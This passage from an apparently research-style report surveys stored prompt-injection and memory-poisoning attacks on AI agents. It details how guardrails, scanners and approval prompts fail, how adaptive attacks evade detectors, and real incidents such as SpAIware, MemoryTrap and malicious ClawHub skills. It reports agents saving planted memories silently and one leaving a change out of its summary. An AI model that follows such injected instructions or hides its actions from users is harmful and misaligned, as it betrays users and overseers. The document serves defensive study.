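| Second action | Email the summary to the accountant's address | Email the summary to the accountant's address |
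| Source of the email instruction | The user | A comment that a stranger left in the file |

Suppose a guardrail scores each action on its own. Reading the file gets the same score in both traces, and so does sending the email. Any combination of the two scores, such as the total or the maximum, is then also the same, so the guardrail flags both traces or neither. If the guardrail is randomized, it flags each trace with the same probability, so its detection rate on such pairs equals its false-alarm rate. Better training can't help, because the guardrail's input doesn't include the information that distinguishes the traces.

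A guardrail that also receives the user's request can tell these two traces apart, but a stored injection can remove that advantage. In Liao and colleagues' customer support attack, the list of pending actions contains an extra upload. At another office, an employee could really have added that upload. The second session could then be word for word the same in both offices, with the same request, file and upload. A monitor that reads the entire second session can't tell which upload is legitimate. It needs a record from the first session of who wrote the entry.

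*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) proves a related limit for systems that authorise actions one by one. The paper sorts violations into eight classes and compares monitors that observe increasing amounts of what the agent does. The weakest monitor detects none of the classes and the strongest detects all eight. No monitor that examines a single execution can detect one of the classes, whatever it observes, because detection requires comparing executions. In a standard example from computer security, one run may not show whether a secret influenced a public answer, so the tester has to repeat the task with a different secret and see whether the answer changes. This limit on single-execution monitors would still hold if the violations were divided into a different number of classes.

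In practice, many checks fall well short of that limit. According to *AgentTrust* (2026), which proposes a system for intercepting unsafe tool use, most production guardrails examine one call at a time.

Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory to see what this kind of testing misses. The attacks involved chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers or slow drift. In an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation, the colleague reports that backdoor triggers and slow drift could evade step-by-step evaluation until their effects appeared in later interactions. Some attacks also looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next before they developed. A monitor that became less strict when the agent's behaviour returned to normal could therefore miss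 them. The article gives no detection rates, so it is evidence that the problem exists but offers little indication of its size.

### Content that changes after the review

A scanner's verdict covers only what it read, but a skill can send the agent to a page that its author rewrites after the scan. The security company AIR tried this in an experiment it made public in June 2026. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traces the account of the experiment to AIR's own report, *The Story of Skills*, by Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo, and checks parts of it against public GitHub records.

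AIR built a skill and described it as a way to create a landing page with Stitch, Google's design tool. It submitted the skill to a GitHub repository with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so the skill appeared under the repository's star count. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

The package contained no malicious code. Its instructions were for the agent to follow the setup documentation on a linked site, treat that documentation as authoritative and handle any installation without troubling the user. Hoppe points out that a careful author might write the same directions for a new, fast-changing tool. The only problem was that the site's address belonged to AIR, not Google.

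At first the link led to Google's real documentation. According to The Hacker News (2026), every scanner that AIR tested, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA and the ones built into the skill directory skills.sh, rated the skill safe. After people installed the skill, AIR replaced the linked page with one that told the agent to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, which used the addresses to count the agents it had reached.

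AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody has independently confirmed this number, and AIR has a commercial interest in it because it sells a service that evaluates the add-ons on customers' agents and runs a marketplace of add-ons it has vetted. The evidence for the method is stronger. Hoppe found the skill file still on GitHub in September 2026 and confirmed that it contains the directions and the misleading link. The Hacker News also notes that the scanners judge only the submitted package.

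Even if the scanners had opened the link during the review, they would have found real documentation, although a scanner that compared the domain with Google's might have noticed the mismatch. To close the gap, a registry would have to recheck the page whenever the agent fetches it, or require authors to include a fixed copy of the documentation in the package. Rechecking could still fail, because a web server can show one page to a known scanner and another to an agent.

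### Text that looks harmless when written and when read

Even a check at the right moment can fail if the text contains nothing suspicious. Xie and colleagues tested four openly available guardrails on XSPI-Bench, once in the first session, when the attacker's text arrives, and once in the second, when the stored text comes back.

| Guardrail | Detected in first session | Detected in second session |
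|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 14.8% | 36.2% |
| Prompt-Guard-86M | 3.7% | 15.3% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M | 0.0% | 0.4% |

The second column covers only attacks that the agent had already stored and loaded again, so the two columns describe different sets of cases. PIGuard's higher rate in the second column therefore doesn't prove that stored text is easier to recognise. If its first-session rate also held for these attacks, running PIGuard in both sessions would catch at most 51% of them (14.8% + 36.2%), and only if it never caught the same attack twice.

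Xie and colleagues conclude that filtering individual prompts cannot reliably stop attacks that cross sessions. Their results support this for the guardrails they tested, but those guardrails are weak. Two of them have only 86 million parameters, and PIGuard belongs to the same family of small classifiers. Llama-Guard-3-8B is larger, but its makers designed it mainly to recognise unsafe content in conversations, and a request to remember a baggage rule isn't unsafe. Xie and colleagues didn't test a frontier model as a monitor, so the table doesn't show how well a strong one would do. They also don't report false alarms, so a detection rate of 36.2% is hard to judge.

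Stronger monitors may still struggle, because a classifier that looks for commands has little to find in a planted false fact. False facts were the most successful kind of attack in XSPI-Bench. To catch one, a monitor would have to detect that the fact is false or that it came from an untrusted source. Screening memories as they are written can also fail, because the rest of the attack may not exist yet. *MemPoison* reports that such defences admit records that look benign and later become harmful, either when the agent retrieves several of them together or when a particular trigger appears.

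### Attackers who adapt to the defence

An attacker can often run a public scanner and revise a skill until it passes. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) found several ways around skill scanners about three weeks before AIR's report. Guardrails have the same weakness, although the papers that introduce them often suggest otherwise.

Papers that propose a defence usually test it against a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) took 12 published defences, some for jailbreaks and others for prompt injection, and built or selected attacks to suit each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

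Their main automated attack on agents is a search in which a language model proposes several injections and the researchers run each one against the defended agent. Another model scores how close each attempt came to succeeding, and the first model uses this feedback to write better versions. The search tries up to 800 injections per scenario. When the defence includes a detector, the attacker also receives the detector's verdict and confidence score.

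The table gives results for two of the four models on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo. The fixed attack is the benchmark's standard template. The share of user tasks completed is calculated over the whole benchmark and shows how much the defence interferes with normal work.

| Defence | Gemini-2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini-2.5 Pro: adaptive attack | Gemini-2.5 Pro: user tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini: user tasks completed |
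|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 75% | 72% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 47% | 76% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% | 69% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 81% | 42% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 49% | 54% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 75% | 77% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 56% | 61% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 71% | 66% |

Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside content. MELON is a detector that runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy task in place of the user's request. If the second run makes the same tool calls as the first, MELON flags the outside text as their cause.

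MELON therefore compares two executions, which *Local Allow, Global Deny* requires for the hardest class of violation. It still failed, because an injection can behave differently in the two runs. With Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios when it had no information about how MELON works. When given the full design, it found injections that acted only during the real task, and success rose to 95%.

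The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, but the search broke the undefended model in 75% of scenarios. Anyone who tested only the fixed attack would have thought the model was safe without a defence. This is another reason to be cautious about GPT-5.4's perfect scores on the same benchmark in the ClawTrojan study.

The results for GPT-5 Mini also qualify the paper's headline claim. The search reached 90% or more in 14 of the table's 28 combinations of four models and seven defences, but none of those 14 involved GPT-5 Mini. The lowest result was 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they haven't shown it.

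People did better than the search. More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes, and at least one of them succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of those scenarios. In one scenario with GPT-5 Mini and prompt sandwiching, only 0.2–0.3% of submissions succeeded, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one successful attack and can then reuse it.

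Many of the successful injections looked like routine office rules, such as logging a change before making it. A detector can't flag these without also flagging a lot of genuine office correspondence. PIGuard resisted the search better than the other detectors and was also the best of the four guardrails in XSPI-Bench. But it cut the share of tasks that Gemini-2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%, a drop that few companies would accept.

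These tests covered single sessions, and the attacker got more feedback than a stranger on a forum would, since the stranger can't watch a victim's agent respond 800 times. The stranger can practise on their own copy of the same product, but would have to guess what the victim's memory contains. In *MemoryDojo*, repeated revision made stored injections much more effective, which suggests that practice works for stored attacks too. The tests also left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text. These defences limit the agent's authority and don't depend on recognising an attack, so the results are not evidence against them.

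Nasr and colleagues don't recommend abandoning detectors, which they consider easy to deploy and useful against unsophisticated attackers. That seems right for the many copied attacks that any public system is likely to receive.

### How false alarms limit detection

PIGuard's effect on ordinary tasks is an example of a general problem. Agents make so many harmless tool calls for every hostile one that even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms.

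The following illustration uses assumed figures, not measurements. A company's agents run 10,000 sessions of 100 tool calls each. Ten of these sessions contain an attack, with one hostile call in each. A detector catches 90% of hostile calls and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It raises 9 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so an employee who investigated every alarm would find an attack about once in 1,100 cases. The share of sessions with at least one false alarm would be

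1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The company can make the detector stricter about what counts as suspicious, but then it catches fewer attacks. How many fewer depends on how well its scores separate hostile calls from harmless ones. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, the trade-off looks like this:

| False-alarm rate per call | Sessions with at least one false alarm | Total false alarms | Hostile calls detected |
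|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 10,000 | 90% |
| 0.05% | 5% | 500 | 62% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 100 | 46% |

To interrupt only one session in a hundred, the company has to let more than half of the attacks through. Even then, it gets about twenty false alarms for each correct one.

With real detectors, false alarms tend to cluster in certain kinds of work, so they would affect fewer sessions than the formula predicts. An attack with several suspicious steps also gives the detector several chances to catch it. If there are three such steps and the verdicts are independent, a detector that flags each step 46% of the time would catch the attack 84% of the time (1 − 0.54^3). Dividing the harm among innocent-looking steps reduces this advantage, because each step then scores much like harmless work.

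*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) measured how false alarms accumulate in a different setting, where monitors check a model's written reasoning for errors. A monitor that judged the reasoning step by step rejected the whole trace if it objected to any step. The share of sound traces it accepted ranged from 17.8% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the monitor to 96.7% with Fable 5. A strong monitor can therefore keep false alarms fairly low over many steps, but a weak one rejects most sound traces. Because the monitor runs at every step, companies have a financial reason to choose a weaker, cheaper model.

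### Judging the whole trajectory

Over a trajectory of a hundred calls, a per-call guardrail makes a hundred decisions, while a detector that judges the complete trajectory makes one. The trajectory-level detector can also relate an email to the request that came before it, which would distinguish the two traces about the sales file.

Researchers usually score such detectors by F1, which combines the share of unsafe trajectories that the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. *DriftNet* (2026), which proposes a detector that also locates the injection within the trajectory, cites a benchmark on which even frontier models reach only 76.7%. *StepGuard* (2026) reports 83.3% on whole trajectories and 84.1% on single actions, using a model with only 4 billion parameters. The paper also finds that guardrails built to judge content generally perform poorly on agent benchmarks,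 especially when they must follow tool use over several steps. Another detector, AgentDoG, was better than its base model at judging whole trajectories but worse at judging single actions.

These results are much better than those of the guardrails in XSPI-Bench, although the tests are too different for a direct comparison. They are still far from what a company would need to block actions automatically. StepGuard's accuracy on whole trajectories was 83.0%. If half of the test trajectories were unsafe, that accuracy and the F1 score would imply that it catches about 85% of unsafe trajectories and wrongly flags about 19% of safe ones. This estimate is rough because the published scores are averages over several benchmarks. In the imaginary company with 10,000 sessions, StepGuard would catch eight or nine of the ten attacks and raise about 1,900 false alarms. That is a real improvement on the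 per-call detector, which raised 10,000 false alarms to catch nine, but someone would still have to investigate nearly one session in five.

The labels in the training data also make stored attacks harder to detect. According to *DriftNet*, AgentDoG's labels mark a trajectory as safe if the agent resisted the injection. This is reasonable for an attack that ends with the session, but most of the memory systems in *MemoryDojo* stored the injection even when the agent ignored it. A detector trained on such labels would learn to pass the session in which the hostile text enters memory.

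A detector that judges only finished trajectories also can't stop an email the agent has already sent. To prevent harm, it has to judge an unfinished run, with less evidence. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, monitors did worse when judging step by step than when they saw a complete trace with its conclusion. The comparison isn't exact, since the step-by-step monitors also made many more decisions, but it suggests that scores on finished trajectories overstate how well the same detector would do during a run.

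Judging the run repeatedly also takes a lot of computation. *AgentTrust* puts a typical Claude Code session at more than 100,000 tokens. If the context grew evenly to 100,000 tokens over 100 tool calls, a monitor that reread everything after each call would process about 5 million tokens, around 50 times as many as a single reading at the end. *AgentTrust* reduces this by saving earlier verdicts and examining mainly the parts that have changed. This carries some risk of missing chains, because an old and apparently harmless passage may matter only because of a new one.

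Finding out which stored text caused the agent's behaviour takes even more computation. The straightforward method is to remove one retrieved memory, run the task again and see whether the result changes. *DriftGuard* (2026) points out that an agent that retrieves *K* memories then needs *K* extra runs. For the agent in *Zombie Agents* that retrieved 50 entries at a time, that would mean 50 extra runs per task. The method might also fail to identify the cause, because about 23 of the 50 entries were hostile, and if any one were removed, the others would still produce the same result.

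Some attacks leave a trace that takes much less work to check. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, studied agents that have to call a memory tool to find out where to send something. For an attack to succeed, such an agent must look up a stored fact before it sends the email, so a monitor can watch for that order of calls without interpreting any text. This works only if the lookup is a visible tool call, which rules out agents whose memory loads automatically. An agent that often looks up colleagues' addresses would also produce the same sequence during ordinary work.

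## Why users do not notice

Users have an advantage over every scanner and guardrail because they know what they asked for and often know the right answer. They would recognise an upload they never requested as wrong if they saw it, but in most of these chains they see very little of what the agent does.

### What appears in the chat

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies emails that lead a personal agent to store a false memory. The Hacker News reports that in one test case, the false memory was that the user's daily sending limit on the payment service Zelle had risen to $10,000. The table shows how such an attack might look to the user.

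| Stage | What the agent does | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Reads the attacker's email with the rest of the inbox | Nothing yet |
| Persistence | Writes the false limit into a memory file | An ordinary summary of the inbox, or no message at all |
| Incorporation | Loads the memory file in a new session | Nothing |
| Activation | Relies on the false limit when the user asks about a payment | A normal answer that doesn't mention the email |

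Personal agents are designed to keep tool calls and intermediate reasoning out of the chat, and their developers treat any leak as a bug. Some agents can display this activity, but users have to turn this on, and an agent that runs all day produces more activity than anyone could follow. Memory files are stored in a folder on the machine that runs the agent, and reading a memory database may require special queries. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues assume that users rarely inspect either, which is plausible, but they didn't measure it.

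Users can read the agent's replies, and models tend to describe what they have done. An agent that saves a memory may well mention it, so the attacker needs the agent to save the injected text without mentioning it.

Scheduled background runs make attacks easier to miss. OpenClaw can wake an agent at intervals to check the inbox. If nothing needs attention, the agent returns a fixed acknowledgement, and by default the harness drops the whole message if it contains no more than 300 characters besides the acknowledgement. Hermes, another personal agent, also lets a scheduled run suppress its message. This is useful because reports of every uneventful check would annoy users.

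### How often the write stays hidden

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built WhisperBench, a benchmark of 108 cases. In each case, the agent processes an inbox containing one malicious email among ordinary ones, then answers a related question later in a new session. An attack fully succeeds only if the agent saves a false memory, its visible reply doesn't reveal the attack, and the memory changes the later answer. The researchers used 52 cases to train a model that writes the malicious emails and tested it on the other 56.

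| Model | Full success, background | Full success, foreground | Memory saved, foreground | Reply gave nothing away, foreground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 82.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% | 51.8% | 51.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% | 92.9% | 80.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.1% | 76.8% | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 75.0% | 42.9% | 96.4% | 51.8% |
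| MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.6% | 21.4% | 98.2% | 21.4% |

The Claude models ran on an agent that the researchers built with Anthropic's development kit, and the other models ran on OpenClaw. In the foreground runs, a user asked for an inbox summary and received a reply.

With most models, the attack did worse in the foreground because the models' replies revealed it more often. MiniMax-M2.5 saved nearly every false memory but printed its reasoning in the chat, where a user could have read it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that these attacks may become harder for users to detect as developers train agents to work without commentary.

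With Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, a user would mostly hear about the attacks that had failed. In the foreground, the agent saved the memory in 29 of 56 runs, and 27 of those were full successes. Its reply did not reveal the attempt in 29 runs. These include the 27 full successes, so at most two were runs without a save. The reply therefore revealed the attempt in at least 25 of the 27 runs in which the agent saved nothing.

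When the user's request also told the agent to report what it had checked and done, the attack's full success rate on OpenClaw fell from 75.0% to 1.8% with GPT-5.4 and from 48.2% to 23.2% with Sonnet 4.6. But GPT-5.4 still saved the false memory in 67.9% of runs, so the user would have to read the report, recognise the problem and delete the entry.

Several features of the test favour the attacker. The researchers kept only cases in which the false memory changed the behaviour of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 when they inserted it directly. Their trained model also matters greatly, since none of five simpler, hand-written kinds of email fully succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. A language model, not a person, judged whether each reply would give the attack away.

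The benchmark also starts with the email already in the inbox. The first author later told The Hacker News that his team had sent the emails through ordinary Gmail, and that more than half of the cases still ended with a saved memory and no explicit notice to the user. OpenClaw objected that it advises operators to pass untrusted email through a separate agent without memory or file tools, a setup the paper didn't test.

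### A finished task with one wrong value

Even a user who reads the final result carefully may find nothing odd. In an example from *MemHarmBench*, published in November 2026, a company's expense record names Northstar Travel as the recipient of a reimbursement. An imported note tells the agent to use Harbor Clearing in future expense summaries, and the agent saves this as a default rule. Someone then removes the note. In a later session, the user asks for a routine summary, and the agent produces a complete one that names Harbor Clearing.

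The summary has the right format and covers the right report. To find the error, the user would have to remember the correct recipient or compare the summary with the original record, which is the work they had delegated. If they did find it, they might take it for an ordinary mistake, because the note is gone.

The benchmark combines 24 attack templates with 12 work settings, making 288 cases. In 192 of them, the malicious instruction is in outside content. In the other 96, it is part of the agent's task and attributed to a collaborator with few privileges. The first session tests whether the agent retains the rule. If it does, the researchers remove the attack content and start a second session with a legitimate task. They tested two agents with two models each and ran every case three times with each combination, for 3,456 episodes.

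The table covers only episodes in which the agent had retained the rule. The middle three columns are for instructions in outside content.

| Agent and model | Followed the rule | Task incomplete or faulty in other respects | Visible anomaly in the run | Followed the rule, direct instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5 | 75.00% | 13.33% | 6.67% | 88.10% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 76.39% | 17.82% | 8.10% | 90.00% |
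| Claude Code, GPT-5 | 62.50% | 12.31% | 3.41% | 81.82% |
| Claude Code, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 59.38% | 16.04% | 3.33% | 75.00% |

When the attack came through outside content, the agent adopted the attacker's choice, completed the task and showed no anomaly in 55.71% of eligible episodes, averaged over the four configurations. The agent followed the attacker's rule 68.3% of the time on average, so in roughly four in five successful attacks (55.71/68.3) it also completed the task and showed no anomaly. The pattern is similar in SkillRelayBench, where the agent served both the user and the attacker in 53.0% of runs.

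These rates cover only episodes in which the agent retained the rule, and the first session makes retention more likely. Its task explicitly asks the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and if the agent doesn't save the rule, the researchers may follow up once in the same session. An agent that merely came across the note while doing something else might retain it much less often. If an agent retained the rule in half of all episodes, a conditional rate of 55.71% would equal about 28% of all episodes.

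The figure does not mean that 55.71% of attacks would escape a person. GPT-5, which was also one of the tested models, judged the runs. An "anomaly" meant something like a loop, a contradiction or repeated actions without progress. The wrong value itself did not count as an anomaly or as a fault in the task. An accountant who knew the supplier might notice Harbor Clearing immediately.

How noticeable an attack is depends on its goal, since replacing one value in a normal document leaves fewer signs than making the agent behave strangely. When the attacker wanted to corrupt code, data or configuration, agents followed the rule in 85.18% of episodes, and in 83.42% they also completed the task and showed no anomaly. When the goal was to disrupt operations or waste resources, agents followed the rule in 35.43% of episodes, and 30.66% of runs showed an anomaly.

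The attack may also harm someone other than the user. With OpenClaw, agents followed 79.58% of retained rules aimed at outside parties, such as the people who receive a shared document. Outside parties never see the agent's conversation or memory, and the user may have no reason to check on their behalf.

Inspecting the agent's memory might not reveal the attack either. In a separate experiment with Claude Haiku 5.5, a seller's image on a web page contained an instruction to remember to rank the seller's product first. The agent later ranked it first in 40.0% of runs, compared with 2.5% after a clean image. In six of the attacked runs, the agent followed this rule even though the researchers' check had not found the complete rule in memory.

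### What people notice in experiments

No published study appears to have tested whether people notice an injection that enters in one session and acts in another. The closest large study tested attacks within a single session. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people ordinary tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, to do with agents that the researchers had compromised. They then asked the participants whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

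Among participants who saw only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed the attack. That rose to 20.0% with a warning beside every reply and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work after suspicious output. Only 2.7% of participants correctly identified what had happened, although 75.3% had said beforehand that they felt confident about spotting problems with AI.

The comparison between warnings may be unreliable, because the paper describes three groups of about 100 people each but reports these results for groups of 183, 60 and 60. The overall level is still low, particularly for the third group, whose alert appeared at the right moment. A real product could show such an alert only if something had already flagged the output.

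People also miss faults that nobody planted to deceive them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with some knowledge of Python completed programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a defect that the basic checks missed, and participants knew these checks didn't cover everything. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5.

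A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of eleven when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small. A stored injection may stay inactive through many correct tasks, and each one gives the user another reason to stop checking.

These participants were better placed to notice a problem than the victim of a stored injection. They had a written list of requirements, the relevant code was on the screen, and checking it was part of the job. The victim would have to connect today's result with a page that the agent read weeks ago. In *Beware EviLLM* (2026), people wrote code with a copy of ChatGPT whose stored custom instructions already contained an attacker's text, so even those participants had no chance to see the text being added.

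### What approval prompts show

Many agents ask the user for approval before they run a command or change a file. This approval prompt is often the only point at which a hidden step becomes visible. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Some ask only whether to allow "this action", so the user has to guess what the action is.

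Users may learn little about a command's effect from reading it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a prompt to approve running a Python setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Wang, Tu and colleagues' poisoned skills worked best when the harmful instruction was inside a script, and a user who saw only the command would have known no more than the model did.

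An explanation written by the model can make users less likely to notice a harmful step. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) warns that a dangerous command can appear with a calm reason, and recommends that the harness show its own warning first. A model that has accepted a planted rule as company policy could, without lying, describe the harmful step as routine.

### How often people approve

Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. But in an experiment the company commissioned, 1,053 paid testers were shown a clearly dangerous command in one prompt during a coding session, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in the session and about 5% when it appeared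 after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real developers, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful.

People who have to click "approve" repeatedly stop paying attention, a problem Anthropic's engineers call approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Many avoid the prompts altogether. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 reports it examined. In 80 of those 105, users had let the agent act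 without asking.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. A harness that learns from past approvals could therefore widen an agent's permissions based on approvals the user gave out of fatigue.

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have used the automatic check unless the user or an administrator chose otherwise. This is an improvement if the check catches more of the dangerous commands, but users also see fewer of the agent's steps.

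### Approving each step without approving the chain

Suppose the developer in the forum example had a harness that asked her to approve every step. She would approve opening a forum thread because she wanted the error explained, and then approve saving a package that claimed to fix it. A week later, she would approve running a release check because she had just asked for a release. Each approval is reasonable given what the prompt shows, but no prompt shows that a stranger on the forum would be sending her access keys to an outside address.

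If she had the same chance as Anthropic's testers of refusing each prompt, and the decisions were independent, she would stop the attack somewhere in

1 − (1 − 0.136)^3 ≈ 36%

of cases. At the 5% rate seen late in long sessions, the figure would be about 14%. Both estimates are probably too high, because the testers faced a command that was dangerous on its face, while each step here looks like ordinary work.

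*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) argues that approval protects users only from the effects they are asked about. In its tests, an attacker who flooded a simulated approver with requests always succeeded when the number of requests was unlimited, and succeeded 45–60% of the time under most designs with limits. The approvers were programs, so these rates are poor evidence of how people would respond, but they show that adding prompts can weaken the protection.

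Anthropic's users were more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented for approval. Users may find a plan easier to judge than a command because it shows how several steps fit together. However, a plan made in the second session would list the release check without showing how the skill behind it reached the disk.

Some steps never trigger a permission request. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than asked without exceeding their permissions. In the Zelle case, the agent would need only its normal access to the inbox and its own memory. A user who approved both during setup might see no further request before the false limit affected an answer.

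## Cases in real products and skill registries

Most publicly reported attacks on agents' memory are demonstrations that researchers ran on their own accounts or machines. Criminals have published many malicious skills, and at least one attack that probably began with a prompt injection changed software on other people's computers. But no public case up to November 2026 appears to show the full pattern, in which a stranger's text enters through a tool response, survives in an agent's memory and harms a user in a later session.

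### SpAIware: spying through ChatGPT's memory

An early demonstration from September 2024 came close to this pattern. Johann Rehberger, who later reported the Copilot flaw CVE-2025-53773, describes it in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on Embrace The Red. When a user asked ChatGPT's macOS app to look at an untrusted website or document, text in it led the model to save an instruction with its memory tool. That instruction then entered every new conversation. It made ChatGPT display an invisible image from the attacker's server, with the user's messages in the image's web address, so each request for the image sent those messages to the attacker. The demonstration completed all four stages of a stored injection in a real product, with the researcher as the only victim.

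Rehberger had reported the image problem in April 2023. OpenAI added a check on web addresses that December, but only in the web version. The macOS and Android apps it released in 2024 had the same weakness. In May 2024, Rehberger reported that outside text could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security one. He demonstrated the whole chain in June, and OpenAI fixed the app in September.

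The fix blocked the images but not the write to memory, so a document could still plant a false fact. In *ZombieAgent*, Radware researchers later used a shared file to save instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it leak data before answering each request. Tenable's *HackedGPT* also lists persistence among the techniques its researchers found in ChatGPT.

### Cisco's attack on Claude Code

Cisco's demonstration against Claude Code, which the security company Aviatrix dates to March 2026, started with ordinary malicious code, not prompt injection. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an April interview with Cisco's Idan Habler, calls it MemoryTrap.

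The user asked Claude Code to set up a code repository, and the agent offered to install the packages it needed from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. An npm package can run a script during installation. Once the user approved, the malicious script changed three things:

- It overwrote the memory files of all the user's projects.
- It added a hook to the global settings, which ran before every prompt and inserted text into the context.
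- It changed the computer's command-line configuration so that automatic memory came back on at each launch, even if the user had disabled it.

The changes survived new sessions and reboots. When the researchers asked the poisoned agent where to store an access key, it recommended putting the key in a source file that the whole team would share, and it gave no security warning. Cisco doesn't report a success rate for this test.

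Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt, which gives the stored text less authority. The change doesn't stop a script from writing to the files, and Cisco mentions no change to the hook. Anthropic holds that scripts running under the user's account may change settings and memory, and that users are responsible for vetting the packages they install.

OpenAI took a similar view of an NVIDIA demonstration in which a compromised code library wrote an AGENTS.md file. The file led Codex to slow down a program and leave the change out of its summary. OpenAI concluded that this added no significant risk beyond that of any compromised library. Both companies are partly right, because code with the user's permissions can steal files without an agent's help. But the poisoned text may remain after the user removes the bad package.

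The companies do fix cases in which the user never approved anything. In their analysis of skill security, Li and colleagues describe two Claude Code flaws that Check Point Research disclosed in February 2026. A repository's settings could run commands before the user had agreed to trust the repository, or redirect the agent's traffic, including login tokens, to an attacker. Updates to Claude Code have fixed both flaws.

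### Malicious skills on ClawHub

In late January 2026, Koi Security began auditing ClawHub, and on 1 February it disclosed a large malware campaign. By 5 February, another security company, Antiy, had linked at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, according to Li and colleagues. One account had published 677 of them. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* reports that the attackers disguised the skills as legitimate add-ons. The skills installed programs that stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The Decoder reports that many of the compromised skills contained no malicious code and instead told the agent to download it.

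ClawHub began hiding any skill with three or more user reports, and OpenClaw partnered with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. Thousands of users may have installed the skills, but there is no count of confirmed victims.

It is less clear whether these attackers altered agents' memory. Gadgil and colleagues write that the ToxicSkills report by the security company Snyk documented a campaign that poisoned MEMORY.md and SOUL.md, the file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. But in the report, Snyk (2026) only warns that malicious skills can poison these files and advises users to check them. It names no skill that did so. In a separate article, Snyk writes that the January attackers "targeted" both files, which doesn't establish that they changed them on anyone's machine.

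Some documented skills write to files that are loaded into an agent's context at every run, but their authors may not have meant any harm. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) analyses a ClawHub skill called devinism, which described itself as an AI religion and a "benign memetic virus". Its installer added reminders to two of these files, SOUL.md and AGENTS.md.

Another skill, wake-up, installed a file that had the agent contact an outside server every four hours for new instructions. It also encouraged the agent to spread the skill to other agents. VirusTotal thought it looked like an art project or social experiment. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, lists what appears to be the same skill as likely malicious because it poisons the agent's memory. Wake-up and the previous skill both show that a public package can change an agent's startup files, but neither is good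 evidence that criminals use this method.

### The July 2026 campaign

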